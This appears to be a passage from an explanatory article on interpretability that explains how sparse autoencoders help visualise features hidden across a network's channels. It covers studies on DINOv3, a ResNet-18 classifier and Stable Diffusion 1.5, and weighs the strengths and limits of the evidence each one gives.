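A unit in the next layer can still detect fruit by multiplying each activation by 0.71, summing the results, subtracting 0.75 and applying a ReLU. Its output is about 0.26 for fruit and zero for a cat or a car alone. An image with both a cat and a car gives 0.67, a false positive, so the scheme only works well if the features rarely occur together.

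No unit in the first of these layers represents fruit. Visualising unit 1 might show a cat, some fruit or a confusing mixture, however good the prior is. The combination (0.71, 0.71) is worth visualising instead, but in a real layer with 768 channels nobody knows in advance which combinations the network uses.

One way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. It learns to rebuild them accurately with only a few entries active at a time. In the example, a successful autoencoder would have one entry each for cats, cars and fruit. Each entry is a feature, and its activation is a simple function of the layer's activations, so gradient ascent can maximise it in the same way as a filter's activation.

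A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of features for the whole layer, so it can find features spread over many filters. DUNE and similar methods would miss these because they split a single filter into parts.

### Are these features easier to read?

Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to visualise 100 random units of DINOv3 and 100 random autoencoder features. GPT-5.4 rated the clarity of the images, giving the units an average of 2.24 and the features an average of 2.90. 28% of the units and 74% of the features scored above 2.5, the team's threshold for success.

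That is a large difference, and the same method produced the images for both the features and the units. But one AI model was the only judge. The team also says it chose the 100 features in its main experiment at random from those with high activations. GPT-5.4's average for those features was also 2.90, so this comparison may have used the same set. If it did, the features had an advantage that the units lacked.

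Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, also tests whether the network uses a feature, which pictures can't show. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One feature was strongly active for golf balls. Activation maximisation for that feature started from noise and produced first circles, then objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

Flovik then edited the network's final weights to weaken or strengthen particular features. Weakening the main feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero but barely changed it for the other classes. Another feature responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Without it, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly at all for churches, probably because the network can also recognise a church by its windows or steeple. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly,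 so the tower feature had apparently been counting as evidence against them.

These experiments connect a picture, a set of photographs and a change in behaviour, which is stronger evidence than any one alone. But they concern the layer just before the output, which is the easiest to interpret because the network has already separated its classes. Flovik found that a single feature often dominated each class, so a picture of the golf ball feature may add little to a picture of the golf ball output. In the middle layers, where hidden filters are hardest to interpret, features may not match anything so familiar.

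### Visualising features inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the network under study. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to both the raw channels of a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, and a feature may play different roles when the image is mostly noise and when it is nearly finished. Szokalski and Modrzejewski find up to three stages of denoising at which a feature is most often among the strongest. For each stage, they run gradient ascent on the compressed image and convert the result into pixels.

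Starting from random noise produced only noise, for both raw channels and features. The diffusion model therefore generated a starting image while the target feature was artificially boosted, a technique called steering.

The results for the raw channels were mostly unclear. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, fur and feathers, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. Another gave butterfly shapes at one stage and noise at the other two. The search succeeded in raising the activations far above their normal range, but it didn't produce readable images.

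The autoencoder's features gave clearer images, including human figures, roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. The most interesting was feature 9984, which produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples were photographs and paintings that had no object or texture in common but shared the same diagonal composition. Someone who looked only at these examples, without seeing the strokes, could easily have missed the pattern.

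The steered images for this feature had no consistent diagonal structure, so the diagonals must have come from the search rather than the starting image. This is a good example of how an optimised image can lead to a guess that real images then support.

The study is weaker evidence that features are generally clearer than channels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged everything by eye, in one layer of one model, and published only a selection of examples. They also tuned the settings separately for channels and features, so the autoencoder was not the only difference between the two sets of images. One feature looked like a muddy crowd at first, then like cables after they increased the random shifts and rotations during the search. Its dataset examples also contained cables, which supports the second reading, but a viewer who saw only the first image would have misread the feature.

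A sparse autoencoder is also one more learned model between the network and the viewer. The network never computes the autoencoder's list of features, and a different autoencoder might divide the same layer differently. Zhou and colleagues stopped training theirs when it accounted for 85% of the variation in the layer's activations, so its features don't capture the remaining 15%.

A feature may also have more than one meaning. One DINOv3 feature responded most strongly to images of a tennis ball. When Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to generate images with lower activations, they got green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. The ball and the court are related, but a search for the strongest input would have shown only the ball.
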